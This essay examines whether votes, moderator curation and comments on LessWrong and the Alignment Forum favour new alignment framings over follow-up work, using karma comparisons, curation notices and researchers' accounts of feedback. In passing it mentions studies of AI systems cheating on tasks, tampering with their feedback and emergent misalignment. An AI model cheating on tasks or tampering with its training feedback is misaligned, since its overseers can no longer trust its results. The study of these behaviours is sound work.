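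| Natural abstraction: "Alignment By Default" (2020) | 177 | Critical review by other researchers (2023) | 246 |
| Reward: TurnTrout's essay (2022) | 400 | TurnTrout's defense of it (2025) | 49 |
| Reward: TurnTrout's essay (2022) | 400 | A newcomer's rebuttal (2022) | −2 |
| The sharp left turn (2022) | 273 | A refinement of the argument (2022) | 82 |
| Shard theory (2022) | 238 | A critique (2022) | 101 |
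| Yudkowsky's "List of Lethalities" (2022) | 870 | "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" (2022) | 862 |
| *AI 2027* (2025) | 676 | A critique of its timeline models (2025) | 372 |

The earlier post is ahead in seven of the eight rows, though in one it leads by only 8 points. This is weaker evidence for the complaint than it looks, because people write follow-ups to ideas that caught on, so the list includes only successful framings.

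That alone can produce a large gap. If both kinds of post do equally well, with a median score of 40 points and about two-thirds of posts scoring between a third and three times that, a framing in the top 2 percent or so gets 360 points or more. If a follow-up's score is unrelated to the original's, the typical follow-up to that framing gets 40, so the gap is at least ninefold even on a site with no bias. Most of the gaps in the table are much smaller, but that isn't evidence of a bias towards follow-ups. The follow-ups in the table are better known than most, and some readers of a famous idea also read its follow-ups. Adding more famous pairs wouldn't remove this survivorship bias.

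Individual pairs can still be informative when something about them rules out an explanation.

#### Natural abstraction

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth developed on LessWrong, holds that most of the detail in a physical system doesn't matter far away from it, that a short summary can capture the detail that does, and that many kinds of mind will learn roughly the same summaries. Someone planning a walk needs to know that there is a tree on the hill but not where each leaf is, and an alien or an AI planning the same walk would probably also form something like the concept "tree". If the hypothesis is true, it may be easier to give an AI goals that refer to things people care about.

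In April 2021 Wentworth announced a project to test the natural abstraction hypothesis. LessWrong's topic page, *Natural Abstraction*, lists the announcement at 168 points, a post nine days later that works through a simple linear case at 41, and a September update on the project at 88. The posts share an author, a topic and a year, so vote inflation and the author's reputation can't account for much of the gap. This comparison supports the complaint better than any other in the table. But the announcement is also easier to read than a post full of matrices, so a small audience for technical work would explain the scores as well as a preference for new ideas would.

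The other natural abstraction pair goes against the complaint. *Natural Abstractions*, from March 2023, summarizes Wentworth's claims, gives formal proofs of several results, and criticizes the program's progress, methods and relevance to alignment. It has 246 points, more than any of Wentworth's own posts with "natural abstraction" in the title, and more than "Alignment By Default", an early and much-discussed post on the idea. Another review of Wentworth's research, by So8res (Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), came out twelve days later and got 175 points.

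Score inflation may account for part of this. If the typical score rose by half between 2020 and 2023, the 177 points of "Alignment By Default" would equal about 266 in 2023, slightly ahead of the critique. Even so, readers clearly didn't penalize a long, technical piece of criticism. The critique also summarized for outsiders a research program scattered over years of posts, and a good summary has a large audience.

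Shorter criticisms did much worse. "Abstractions are not Natural" got 25 points, a post arguing that the hypothesis would be bad for alignment if true got 29, and two brief objections by Charlie Steiner got 37 and 31. But many supportive posts on the same page scored about as low, including two that offered new framings. An introduction to a variant based on how brains learn got 34, and a "contrapositive" version of the project got 4.

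#### Reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, TurnTrout argued that rewarding an AI during training doesn't normally produce an AI that wants reward. An agent trained to fetch pizza, for example, may end up wanting pizza rather than reward. The essay defines a reward optimizer as an agent that would reliably choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without the reward.

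On the 2026 copy of LessWrong's *Reward Functions* topic page, the essay has 400 points and its 2025 sequel has 49. In the sequel, TurnTrout argued that recent cases of AI systems cheating on their tasks don't refute the essay. The essay has had three more years to collect votes, but it already had 341 points after 17 months, so age explains little of the gap. Two other TurnTrout posts on the page were published within three months of the essay. A question about what goes wrong with rewarding an AI for making people smile got 90 points, and a note on four meanings of the word "loss" got 46. The sequel therefore scored about as well as TurnTrout's ordinary posts, and the essay scored unusually high.

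*Reward is the optimization target*, the rebuttal at −2, seems to have been its author's first post on the site. Its score is weak evidence that readers reject criticism, because nobody can tell from one post by an unknown author whether they disliked the criticism, the argument or the writing.

It isn't clear that the essay was new. A commenter who co-wrote "Risks from Learned Optimization", the 2019 paper that introduced mesa-optimizers, said the essay's basic conceptual point was already entirely in that paper. The reply was that this covered only half of the essay. "Utility ≠ Reward", a 2019 post on closely related ground, has 131 points. If the commenter was right, readers gave three times as many points to a clear restatement as to the earlier version, and they were rewarding the writing or the name. Anyone classifying posts as new or old would have to take a side in this dispute.

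Some follow-up work has no score of its own. In September 2023, TurnTrout added a note to the essay limiting its claims to one family of training methods. Any votes this correction earned counted toward the essay's score.

#### What specialists voted for

The reward posts also allow a small test of the audience explanation, which predicts that framings should have a smaller lead in Alignment Forum karma. The Alignment Forum's *Reward Functions* shows that score for posts on the same topic:

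| Post | LessWrong karma | Alignment Forum karma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TurnTrout's essay (2022) | 378 | 94 |
| Experiments on whether cheating generalizes across tasks (2024) | 81 | 43 |
| Draft papers on AI systems tampering with their feedback (2020) | 47 | 28 |

On LessWrong, the essay has 4.7 times as many points as the experiments and 8 times as many as the draft papers. On the Forum, those ratios fall to 2.2 and 3.4, which are large changes in the predicted direction. The essay still leads there, which may be because specialists like framings too or because it was a very good essay. Three posts are too few to establish a pattern, and Forum voters see the LessWrong scores, but the same comparison for a few hundred posts would be easy and well worth doing.

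#### Disagreement and correction at the top of the list

The "List of Lethalities" pair is the strongest evidence against the complaint. "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is partly a response to Yudkowsky's list. In December 2023 it was 8 points behind that list, but *10 Types of LessWrong Post* reports that it later took first place on the whole site. Before that, a post arguing against donating to Yudkowsky's organization had held the top spot for many years. Although the same article describes posts that coin a name for something as the most common way people try to move the discussion forward, the most-upvoted post has usually been an argument with somebody.

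Other accessible corrections also do well. The critique of *AI 2027* has a little over half as many points as the original, but it ranks 22nd on LessWrong's list of the top posts of 2025, ahead of a paper introducing "emergent misalignment" (narrow training that makes a model behave badly in general), which ranks 38th. LessWrong's top posts of 2026 include a check of how people's predictions about AI in 2025 turned out, with 244 points, and "No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet", with 236. In 2022, a rebuttal of the theory that lithium is causing rising obesity got 441 points.

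A general reader can follow the dispute in all of these, and most of them correct a claim that many readers had already heard. They fit the audience explanation well and are hard to reconcile with a general preference for novelty. They are much weaker evidence against the narrower complaint that votes disfavor technical follow-ups.

### Links compared with votes

Users can also reward a post by linking to it. *2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count*, published by a member of the LessWrong team in December 2023, counts how many other posts on the site link to each post from 2022. The post on latent adversarial training, the idea that a commenter had thought might have the fewest votes relative to its promise, had 40 points and links from 11 posts. Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky had 862 points and links from 27. The first post therefore had about one link for every 4 points and the second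 about one for every 32, which gives the commenter's impression some support.

In three pairs of posts, however, links favored the original more than karma did. The sharp left turn is the idea that an AI's abilities might suddenly extend to many new areas while its good behavior does not. The post that introduced it had 3.3 times the karma of the post refining it, but 12 times the links (96 against 8). Shard theory explains human values as a collection of drives that past rewards have built up. The original had 2.4 times the karma of its critique and 7 times the links. Yudkowsky's list and Christiano's reply had almost the same karma, but the list had nearly 6 times the links.

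In all three pairs, then, authors favored the earlier post more than voters did. This may be mostly mechanical, since anyone who uses a term tends to link to the post that defined it, whether or not they think the idea is right. Still, it's awkward for the view that voting is what gives framings their prominence. (The published table has only the 100 posts whose linking posts had the most karma between them, so the typical follow-up isn't in it.)

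### How to test the claim properly

A proper study would draw a random sample from all alignment posts in some period, say 2021 to 2025, including those that got no votes except the author's own. If scores vary as widely as in the invented example above, an 80 percent chance of detecting a twofold difference would require about 40 posts of each kind, and the same chance of detecting a 25 percent difference would require about 380 of each. A few people could read the 80 posts in the smaller sample in a couple of weeks, so it's a little surprising that nobody has done this.

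Sorting the posts is harder. Coders should work without seeing the score, author, date or comments, and at least two should read each post so the study can report how often they agree. They should also judge three things separately: whether the main idea is new to the site, whether the post makes claims that could turn out to be false, and how much a reader needs to know already. Otherwise researchers could easily mistake a preference for accessible posts for a preference for novelty.

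Blinding will only partly work, because anyone who knows the field well enough to judge whether an idea was new in 2022 will recognize "Simulators" from its first paragraph and remember that it was popular. Coders who don't recognize it can't easily tell whether it was new. As a compromise, the study could give less experienced coders a search tool restricted to earlier posts, then check whether the result changes without the items the expert coders recognized.

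The comparison itself could be a regression along these lines:

log(votes) = β × new + author + month + topic + length + error

"New" is 1 for a new framing and 0 for follow-up work, and e^β is the ratio of votes between the two kinds, other things being equal. A β of 0.22 would mean that new framings get about 25 percent more votes than follow-up work. The author term compares posts by the same person, which controls for reputation and most of the difference in self-votes, but only authors who have written both kinds of post contribute to the estimate. The month term controls for inflation. Counting votes instead of points avoids vote weights and negative scores, which have no logarithm, but it makes a heavily downvoted post look popular. The study should therefore repeat the analysis with scores, perhaps by ranking the posts within each month. It should also leave out posts only a few weeks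 old.

Some controls could remove the effect the study is trying to measure. If framings get more votes because they're easier to read, controlling for readability will shrink β towards zero. Follow-ups would still be at a disadvantage, but because of their smaller audience. Controlling for length raises a similar problem, since follow-ups are often long because they have to explain the earlier idea first. The study should report β with and without these controls, and compare LessWrong karma with Alignment Forum karma for the posts that have both.

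It should also report each kind of post's median score and how many of each kind got more than, say, 200 points, since an average alone could hide a few very high scores.

Even a large and robust β wouldn't prove that voters are biased, because posts that offer new framings might be better. Testing this would require people who can judge the technical work to rate some of the posts for quality without knowing their scores. Most people who could do that already read the site, so the hardest part would probably be finding enough who haven't seen the posts or voted on them.

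## What moderators choose to curate

LessWrong's moderators choose which posts to curate by reading them rather than counting votes. They can see the scores, so they aren't the blind raters that a proper study would need, but they are free to choose a post with few votes. If votes do favor new framings over follow-up work, curating more follow-up work would be an obvious way to compensate.

### What curation is worth

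When moderators curate a post, they put a star next to its title, feature it on the home page alongside the two previous picks, and email it to subscribers. According to LessWrong's FAQ, the mailing list had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, and more than half of them typically opened the email. That is at least 15,000 people, though some will already have seen the post.

Nobody has published how many votes this brings in. If 1 percent of those 15,000 people upvoted the post, it would gain at least 150 points. Wentworth's announcement of the natural abstraction project has 168 in total. Even 15 points would be a significant gain for a technical post with 40.

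Moderators look for posts that seem to them "especially well-written, insightful, instructive, or otherwise important". These stated criteria don't include novelty or follow-up work, though "otherwise important" could cover almost anything. Moderators choose only from front-page posts and almost never pick news that won't matter in a few years. That probably gives conceptual posts a slight advantage, because a concept can stay useful for a decade, while measurements of a particular AI model go out of date when the next model comes out. Curation may also favor accessible posts for the same reason that votes do, since good writing matters more when the audience is a general mailing list.

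According to the FAQ, moderators curate about three posts a week. The May 2026 crawl contains 738 curated posts, so if curation began with the site's relaunch in 2017, the average has been roughly 1.6 a week, just over half the stated pace. The pace may have varied, so three a week could still have been right at some point. The crawl has about 30 front-page posts for every curated one. Most good posts therefore aren't curated, whether they introduce new concepts or extend, test or correct old ones, and we can infer very little from moderators passing over any particular post.

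### Eighteen curation notices

When moderators curate a post, they usually leave a comment that starts with "Curated" and gives a reason. Eighteen of these notices, nearly all on alignment posts, give a rough idea of what moderators like. *All of Raemon's Comments + Replies*, one moderator's comment history, contains four from about March and April 2025. Raemon wrote a fifth around the same time, and another moderator wrote a sixth. The Alignment Forum's version of that history has twelve more, which are undated but apparently from 2023 and 2024.

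This is a convenience sample. One person wrote 17 of the 18 notices, none is from 2026, and one of the 2025 posts may not be about alignment at all. The table sorts them by the main reason the moderator gave:

| Main reason for curating | 2025 | About 2023–2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New concept, method or set of ideas | 0 | 6 |
| Important question or point | 2 | 3 |
| Concrete predictions | 2 | 0 |
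| Experimental result | 1 | 1 |
| Review of earlier work or of an old disagreement | 0 | 2 |
| Clear explanation of a concept | 1 | 0 |
| Correction of an earlier post | 0 | 0 |

New ideas are the largest group, at a third of the total. The 18 notices aren't a random sample, and even if they were, the true share could be anywhere from about 16 to 56 percent. The count also depends on how the notices are sorted. Someone who counted only explicit praise for a concept or a way of dividing up a problem would find two new ideas, while a generous reader could find eight. Moderators also curated Wei Dai's November 2025 essay *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, which separates the safety problems that company leaders and policymakers can understand from those they can't. The distinction matters, Dai argues, because leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI while a problem they understand remains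 unsolved, but may well deploy one when the problem is obscure. This is clearly a new framing, and counting it would bring the total for new ideas to seven.

We can't tell from this whether moderators have a preference without knowing what they had to choose from. If authors write three new framings for every experimental paper, moderators with no preference would produce six notices for framings and two for experiments. Anyone could use the May 2026 crawl to collect every notice from 2025 and early 2026 and sort the posts that moderators passed over, which would take a few days at most.

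### What the moderators praised

The individual notices are more informative. Raemon curated one post for being a "helpful way of carving up the AI safety space", which is close to what the critics say the site rewards. Another post introduced the idea of a conflationary alliance, a group of people held together by a word that they use in different senses. Raemon curated it partly because the concept was helpful, despite thinking that the second half of the post didn't argue especially well that such an alliance exists around the word "consciousness". Raemon also liked that the author did some field work and was clear about how.

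Raemon also curated an interpretability paper as a "good/healthy incremental advance", despite being unsure whether the method would scale or solve the core problems. Raemon liked its early tests of whether the same features turn up in different models, and its explanation of why the researchers had moved away from one approach. This notice shows little preference for novelty. Raemon called the other experimental post, from early 2025, "one of the more interesting results" in alignment for some time, but warned that identifying some kind of vector inside a model doesn't mean that anyone understands what it represents.

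At least half of the notices contain a reservation like these. Raemon doubted that experiments on deliberately misaligned models would reveal much about what happens in practice, at least in their early stages, but curated a post proposing them because it offered a way to make alignment something people can study scientifically. Curation, like an upvote, seems to mean roughly "more people should see this", so a star doesn't certify that a post is right.

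In the sampled notices, moderators never gave the correction of a particular earlier post as their main reason for curating. Several curated posts do, however, argue against something many readers believed. Neel Nanda cautioned readers against trusting people's opinions on AI strategy too readily, using himself as an example. The moderator Raemon thought the point was important but that it left open how anybody should evaluate such opinions. Another moderator curated a set of predictions that AI would progress less than many people expected, calling it one of the best cases for that view. The moderator said the post was "less timeless" than many curated posts, but would be interesting to reread in two years, and that people should record detailed predictions more often. This suggests that moderators do value timelessness, but will set it aside for a post specific enough to turn out wrong.

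Two of the older posts did revisit earlier work. One laid out open problems in decision theory, with links to existing discussion. In the other, Holden Karnofsky worked through a disagreement with Nate Soares. Raemon praised the post's serious attempt to state Soares's view in terms Soares would accept. Raemon could see why people might not want to spend more time on long-standing disagreements, but found it scary that so many major ones were still unresolved.

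Moderators curate only posts, but their notices also bring some attention to follow-up work in the comments. Raemon curated the decision theory post partly for its comment section, where several longtime contributors had responded. In the notice for the post that divided up the field, Raemon endorsed a commenter's clarification that ruling out one class of failure wouldn't make anyone completely safe. In the notice for the 2025 experiment, Raemon pointed readers to a commenter who had offered a different interpretation of the result, with concrete predictions to test it.

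Distillations, which rewrite existing research to make it easier to understand, may be at a disadvantage with the moderator Raemon. Raemon thought some had been great, but that many were so mediocre that seeing the word in a title now prompted a slight flinch. Raemon attributed this to how much skill good distillation takes. A good explanation of an old idea would probably do better with Raemon if its title didn't call it a distillation.

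### The bar for newcomers

Moderators ask new users for nearly the opposite. According to LessWrong's guide for new users, a first post or comment is more likely to pass review if its author knows the earlier discussion of the topic and builds on it. In 2023, a draft list of common reasons for rejection began with failing to "acknowledge or build upon" well-known responses and objections. The person who drafted it conceded that newcomers could easily miss a lot, since the core readings alone ran to over half a million words.

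The standard is particularly high for posts about AI, because so many people now arrive wanting to write about it. The rule is meant to catch authors such as a newcomer who presents an entirely new theory of alignment without referring to anyone else's. New users may still question positions that are common on the site, and the guide suggests responding to the existing arguments by showing why they're wrong. Under this rule, a newcomer's careful correction of a famous post should therefore have a better chance than a grand framework.

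In the 2023 discussion, one participant thought there was something sketchy about rejecting criticism, given the risk of groupthink, but also thought that much of the criticism repeated old arguments. Another wanted moderators to distinguish between people who challenge a basic assumption, which the participant considered fine, and people who raise an objection that others have already spent hundreds of hours answering. That distinction is hard to draw quickly, because a moderator who has heard an objection many times may not notice when a new version is better.

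It's also unclear how often moderators apply the rule. By 2025 they were spending much of their effort on text written by language models, and Raemon mentioned rejecting such work or warning its authors several times a day. A commenter under *Raemon's Shortform* suspected that chatbots were sending people to the site, and spent 20 minutes asking several where to post such text. All of them suggested LessWrong. LessWrong's *Moderation Log*, where moderators list rejected posts, shows that in mid-2025 they rejected one post for relying on a language model and another for being "difficult to evaluate, with potential yellow flags".

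That second reason could easily work against follow-up work. Moderators have many submissions to get through, and the guide asks new users to make their main point clear quickly. An unknown author who reports a subtle flaw in somebody's training experiment may need several pages to establish that there is a flaw at all. (An established author doesn't have this problem, because moderators no longer hold their posts back for review.)

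The filter also complicates comparing votes, because rejected posts don't appear in the crawl. Say newcomers submit 100 new framings, and moderators reject 80 that would have averaged 1 point each. If the other 20 average 21 points, the crawl includes only those 20, though all 100 would have averaged 5. Moderators presumably reject some follow-ups too, but if they reject a larger share of the framings, the remaining framings will look more popular than framings in general would have been. This is another form of survivorship bias, and sampling forgotten posts wouldn't remove it, because the rejected posts were never published.

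One could defend treating experienced and early-career researchers differently, since someone who has spent years on a problem is more likely to know when a framing is really new and which old ones it should replace. The drawback is that people early in their careers, who might do well with a modest test of somebody else's idea, mostly see moderators curate other kinds of work.

### Whether curation corrects the vote

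Karma isn't among the published criteria for curation, but moderators can hardly avoid seeing it. habryka, who helps run the site, defended visible scores as a guide to what to read. Raemon noticed the karma of one of their own posts rise slowly and then fall back over a day. Moderators who use scores to decide what to read probably also use them to find posts to curate.

That would limit how far curation could correct the vote, even if moderators wanted it to. If 10 percent of framings and 4 percent of follow-ups scored high enough for a moderator to read them, and the moderator was twice as likely to curate a follow-up as a framing after reading it, framings would still be 1.25 times as likely to be curated (10 to 8). Without the moderator's preference, they would be 2.5 times as likely (10 to 4). But anyone who looked only at the list of curated posts would conclude that moderators slightly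 preferred framings.

When moderators curated *AI 2027*, they mostly followed the crowd, since the scenario would have been famous without being curated. Raemon praised the research behind it and liked that it was concrete enough to disagree with, but thought a third scenario would have kept its two endings from coming across as a rhetorical device. Raemon also disclosed having taken part in one of the war games that informed it, and said that Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, had done a lot of work on the project's website. These ties aren't improper, but they show another way curation can depart from a neutral reading of the archive, because moderators know some of the authors and are more likely to have followed their work for years.

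There is slight evidence that moderators also curate posts that were not already popular. The podcast that carries an audio version of Dai's essay includes every curated post and every post with at least 125 karma. There would be no need to list curated posts separately if they all reached 125, so some presumably don't. A post that stays below 125 even after going out to 30,000 subscribers probably wasn't very popular beforehand. One would expect posts like the decision theory problems and the incremental interpretability paper to be in that group, since few readers could judge them.

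Final scores can't show whether moderators curate work that voters neglected, because curation raises those scores. A curated post with 200 points may have had 180 when a moderator chose it, or 60. The team could compare each curated post's karma just before it was chosen with that of other front-page posts of the same age. If curated follow-ups typically had much lower scores at that point than curated framings, moderators would be promoting work that voters had neglected. If both kinds were already near the top of the page, curation would mostly be bringing more readers to popular posts.

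## What comments and reviews give an alignment post

An author whose post gets 40 points knows that some people liked it, but not what they liked or whether any of them checked the argument. The author can learn both from comments, so a few good ones may be more useful to a researcher than the karma. Most posts don't get many comments. In the May 2026 crawl of LessWrong, the mean is 19.7 comments per post, but the median is 4 and about a quarter of posts have none. The less-discussed half of posts therefore received at most about 5 percent of all comments.

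These figures cover the whole site, not just alignment. They also count every comment equally, whether it is a careful correction, a joke or an off-topic argument. Nobody seems to have classified the comments by quality to see whether new framings get better ones than follow-up work does. The available evidence is researchers' accounts, mostly from 2021 to 2023, of the feedback they get.

### Publishing as late as possible

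Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, gave one of the bleakest accounts of feedback on the Alignment Forum. Shimi wrote that publishing there brought no feedback 99 percent of the time, whereas sharing a draft as a private Google document always brought some useful remarks. The 99 percent is presumably a loose figure. Shimi would have preferred to use the Forum as the main source of feedback, because it was public and reached more researchers, but settled on publishing as late as possible, after private readers had given all the help they could.

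Shimi couldn't easily publish first and ask for comments afterwards. The people worth asking already read the Forum, so if they hadn't commented, they had apparently chosen not to, and asking them felt like whining. Shimi also couldn't tell who had read the post and had nothing to say, who meant to comment later, and who hadn't seen it. Someone suggested sending people the link as soon as the post went up, but Shimi thought that would feel pushy too.

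Shimi thought good feedback requires a bit of obligation. Someone who receives a colleague's draft feels obliged to reply, and a journal's reviewer has agreed to review the paper, but the reader of a public post has no such obligation. Shimi had just spent a couple of hours on a colleague's 25-page draft, but admitted to having left no decent feedback on the Forum for quite some time.

If this is common, a lot of follow-up work is not public. A colleague who finds a flaw in a framing while it is still a draft has tested it as much as someone who posts a critique, but earns no karma, and other readers never learn about the flaw. Newcomers lose the most, as Shimi pointed out, because they don't know anyone to send a draft to.

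### Three researchers review posts in public

In February 2021, Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret started reviewing Forum posts. According to *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, they wanted to learn more about what peer review for alignment would look like. They planned to ask authors and readers whether each review had helped, and eventually to write guidelines for an official review process. Members of the LessWrong team supported the project but didn't run it.

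In *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review* (2021), Shimi asked which Alignment Forum posts to review. All five people who answered suggested at least one of their own posts. Charlie Steiner had never received feedback on one post. Gordon Seidoh Worley couldn't tell whether people had ignored a method because they disagreed with it or found it too obvious. Another author had cowritten a post on why quantum computing *wouldn't* help with alignment, and some readers had then asked why it would. John Wentworth listed five posts for people to try to refute, but didn't want exploratory ideas to be treated this way by default.

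The announcement said that wanting feedback on your own post was a good reason to suggest it, so we can't tell from the five answers how common the problem was. But several of the neglected posts proposed new frameworks or methods, so even if such posts have an advantage in votes, they didn't reliably get a serious reading.

Daniel Kokotajlo recommended starting with the posts that had the most karma, because flaws matter more where more people believe the argument. The reviewers began with his own post, "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute". An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, so +12 OOMs means a trillion times more computing power. Kokotajlo argued that this would very probably be enough for AI developers to build AI that transforms the world, and that people who agreed should expect such AI sooner.

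The reviewers objected that the post's argument mattered only if someone could get that much computing power soon. Kokotajlo replied, under *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"*, that the post didn't assume this. He argued that if 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs) would almost certainly be enough, people have to move the probability they had placed above 12 down. Some of it should land at 6 or below, which developers might reach fairly soon. One reviewer admitted misreading a sentence as putting most of the probability *at* 12 OOMs, when Kokotajlo had written *by* 12, but still didn't see why examples that need 12 OOMs should change anyone's mind about 6.

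A participant then used two coins to show how the step could fail. You score 1 if the first coin lands heads, 2 if it lands tails and the second lands heads, and 3 if both land tails, so the chances are 50, 25 and 25 percent. Suppose you learn that the second coin landed heads, which rules out a 3. If you scale up the other two chances in proportion, you get 67 and 33 percent. The right answer is 50 and 50, because the second coin doesn't affect the first. In the same way, ruling out "more than 12" needn't make "6 or fewer" much more likely. Kokotajlo answered that learning about the second coin also rules out half of the ways to score 1, so the ordinary method works once you list all the cases. They then discussed whether the AI question has the same structure as the coins.

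This exchange began with a misunderstanding, but it did what a review should. By the end it had made clear which assumption the argument depends on, which neither the post nor the review had done. The review got 65 karma and 21 comments, about five times the median, although it was more likely than most to get attention because three regulars wrote it and the post was about how soon transformative AI might arrive.

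Perret wrote the second review, of Abram Demski's "Learning Normativity", a research agenda on how an AI could learn norms from human feedback when none of it is fully reliable. Shimi, Collman and Perret found the post thought-provoking, but disputed its main example, language learning, because the many uses of language have conflicting standards and no single ideal. They also thought the technical last part belonged in a separate post. They noted that the agenda didn't argue that its problems were critical for safety, though Demski had argued this in a later post. Most of the review concerns the details of the work, and rather little of it addresses whether anyone should be doing it.

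One commenter disliked the idea of public reviews and thought reviewers should ask for the author's permission, since the author's friends will read the review and fear of a bad one might stop people from sharing unfinished ideas. One of the reviewers thought that anyone publishing for other researchers should value a thoughtful review, but agreed that reviewers should at least notify authors first.

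The three reviewers don't seem to have published the planned guidelines or explained why they stopped reviewing. The obvious guess is that it took too much time away from their own research.

### The case for a journal

Shimi also proposed a more formal kind of review in *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*. Shimi thought that reviews at machine learning conferences rarely considered alignment, and that comments on the Forum were rarely as deep as those reviews. The journal would publish signed reviews alongside each paper, and at least one reviewer would preferably come from a different part of the field. Authors would have to explain how their research helps align AI.

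Many of the objections to a new alignment journal were about prestige. One commenter had heard safety researchers dismiss papers just because they had appeared in an existing journal on artificial general intelligence. Another thought a new journal would do little for anyone's career until it had well-known professors as editors and more than 20 great papers a year that the top venues wouldn't take. The commenter estimated that there were about two such papers a year at the time. A third worried that a separate journal would isolate alignment from the rest of AI research.

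Others doubted that peer review helps authors much. Someone with a few physics publications said the only useful thing a reviewer had ever pointed out was a typo in an equation, but later became more open to peer review after hearing that it works well in some places. Another commenter said journals mostly provide quality control, which is different from feedback that advances a field, such as a suggestion to combine two ideas. They thought such suggestions were more likely in private documents and comment sections, but rarely left any on the Forum. They went months without reading it, and by the time they caught up, they had little motivation to comment on a two-month-old post.

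As a smaller first step, Shimi suggested a system of tokens. Anyone who reviewed a Forum post would earn a token, which they could exchange for a review of one of their own posts. Regulars would start with a few tokens, and newcomers could earn one by writing a good distillation of existing work. The system would thus reward two kinds of follow-up work, reviews and distillations, with reviews, which Shimi thought were what authors lacked most. Its weakness is that established researchers, who would be the best reviewers, would have the least use for tokens because their colleagues already read their drafts.

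### What reviewers would talk about

In early 2023, a member of the LessWrong team asked people to review alignment posts as part of the site's yearly review, in *Review AI Alignment posts...*. The post implied that Rohin Shah (rohinmshah) was among those who wanted more reviewing. Shah agreed in reply that a lot of alignment work was confused or stated points without arguing for them, but doubted that reviews would help. Reviewers would have to reason better than the authors, which Shah thought unlikely. Shah also expected them to repeat old disagreements about whether the work was worth doing at all, and to say little about its details.

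Another commenter answered that reviewers don't have to make fewer mistakes than authors, only different ones. Suppose a post has ten errors that its author missed, and the reviewer is a worse researcher who notices just three errors in ten. If the two have unrelated blind spots, the review still catches about three. If both learned the field from the same posts, it may catch none. Shah agreed to having overstated the point but kept the prediction, because people who comment on the two sites don't seem good at engaging with details and often don't know enough machine learning to judge a technical paper. (Shah wasn't confident about this, and didn't want to stop anyone from trying.)

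Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, largely agreed with Shah. An organizer of the yearly review found their position self-defeating, because they presumably thought they reasoned better than the writers who frustrated them, so they could write good reviews themselves.

Shah answered that they already did, mostly in private. Shah had written several detailed reviews as comments over the previous six months or so, but usually sent feedback directly to authors. Making that feedback public would take perhaps ten times as much work, since strangers need more explanation and Shah would hold a public review to a higher standard. Shah also guessed that public reviews were worth little to anyone but the author. Readers of dense posts, by contrast, said they don't comment because they don't feel competent to.

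Seb Farquhar didn't think private feedback was enough when he was considering a journal that would pay reviewers and send out first reviews within about two weeks. Criticism from people who think differently is uncomfortable to receive and hard work to give, so authors probably ask for too little of it and colleagues offer too little. That fits the coin example, since private readers are mostly people the author already knows, who are more likely to share the author's blind spots.

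A later exchange, in *All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies*, went roughly as Shah had predicted. It concerned debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge. Collman, one of the three reviewers from 2021, asked why people should expect this research to make anyone safer, and worried that it would produce methods that seem to work and then fail catastrophically. Shah saw this as an argument against nearly all alignment work and, after several long comments, declined to continue, saying that discussions with people who think all such work does net harm usually aren't useful. Other participants did raise technical points, such as whether a judge could rely on a debate between AIs slightly smarter than people.

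But a comment can also tell an author something a vote can't, which is that much of a post isn't new. Around April 2025, another user posted an idea for training an AI system to examine itself the way a detective would, looking for evidence of dishonesty. Collman replied that debate already aimed at the same benefits, and gave the page numbers of the relevant discussion in a recent Google DeepMind paper. The post's author thanked Collman, strongly upvoted the comment, and conceded that much of the post was no longer novel.

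Another critic in the 2023 thread made nearly the opposite complaint to Shah's, and thought commenters tend to pick on one small point, after which people lose sight of the big picture. Both descriptions may be accurate for the threads each person remembers, so a few people's memories are weak evidence of what comments are usually like. People who were happy with the comments they got also had little reason to join a discussion of how to fix reviewing.

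These accounts show that some capable researchers deliberately keep their best criticism off the sites, for believable reasons, but they don't show how many do. Nobody in these discussions compared comments on framings with comments on follow-ups, so the accounts can't show whether one kind of post gets more useful feedback than the other. Someone could test this by taking 40 posts of each kind and marking whether each comment is about the details of the work, whether the work is worth doing, or neither. There have been few first-hand accounts since early 2023, and a researcher today may well get a different response.

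### Theories that make no early predictions

Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, complained in 2023 that alignment theorists often protect their ideas from being proved wrong. Turner thought that words like "pre-paradigmatic" and "deconfusion" helped them do this, and that it was no coincidence that many of the field's standard ideas make no testable predictions until AI has begun to advance extremely fast. Turner also said that people rarely made bets or quantitative forecasts about the risk, and that comment threads rarely changed anyone's important beliefs. This was one of Turner's main reasons for losing interest in commenting. To Turner, some readers seemed to think that no experiment done before that rapid advance could matter, and seemed ready to replace any philosophical argument that failed with another.

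Turner wrote one of the site's most popular framings, so the complaint is hard to attribute to envy. It also suggests how comments could favor framings even if commenters don't prefer them. If a theory predicts nothing that anyone can check this year, commenters can question its assumptions but can't report that it failed. Someone who runs an experiment to test it may be told that the experiment has nothing to do with the real problem.

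A commenter who shared some of Turner's frustration said that in 2019, people on the site treated building a robot that could clean a room without breaking the vases as a serious part of alignment. The commenter expected that if someone built such a robot, many of the same people would say they had never considered it the hard part. Others remembered it differently. One quoted an old comment warning that a method might work for housecleaning robots and still fail for an AI much smarter than people. So at least some people had made this point in advance, though the quote doesn't show how many.

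The main reply to Turner was that some dangers give little warning. One defender of these theories expected AI to look great until it exploded, and compared demanding early predictions to asking for predictions about the cryptocurrency exchange FTX before it collapsed. Another thought that people who demand immediate bets unintentionally trap the theory's defenders, who look evasive if they refuse and will probably lose if they accept, because the theory predicts nothing unusual in the short term.

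Turner's side answered that evidence favors whichever theory gave it the higher probability. Suppose one theory gives each of three independent events a 90 percent chance, and a vaguer one gives each a 50 percent chance. If all three happen, the evidence favors the first theory by (0.9 / 0.5)³, or about 5.8 to 1. The defender accepted the principle but denied that it applied, since both theories predicted much the same thing for the next few years. If both give 90 percent, the ratio is 1 and the events favor neither theory. Turner's side replied that a theory of AI risk should be based on a theory of how today's AI works, which makes plenty of predictions that can be checked now.

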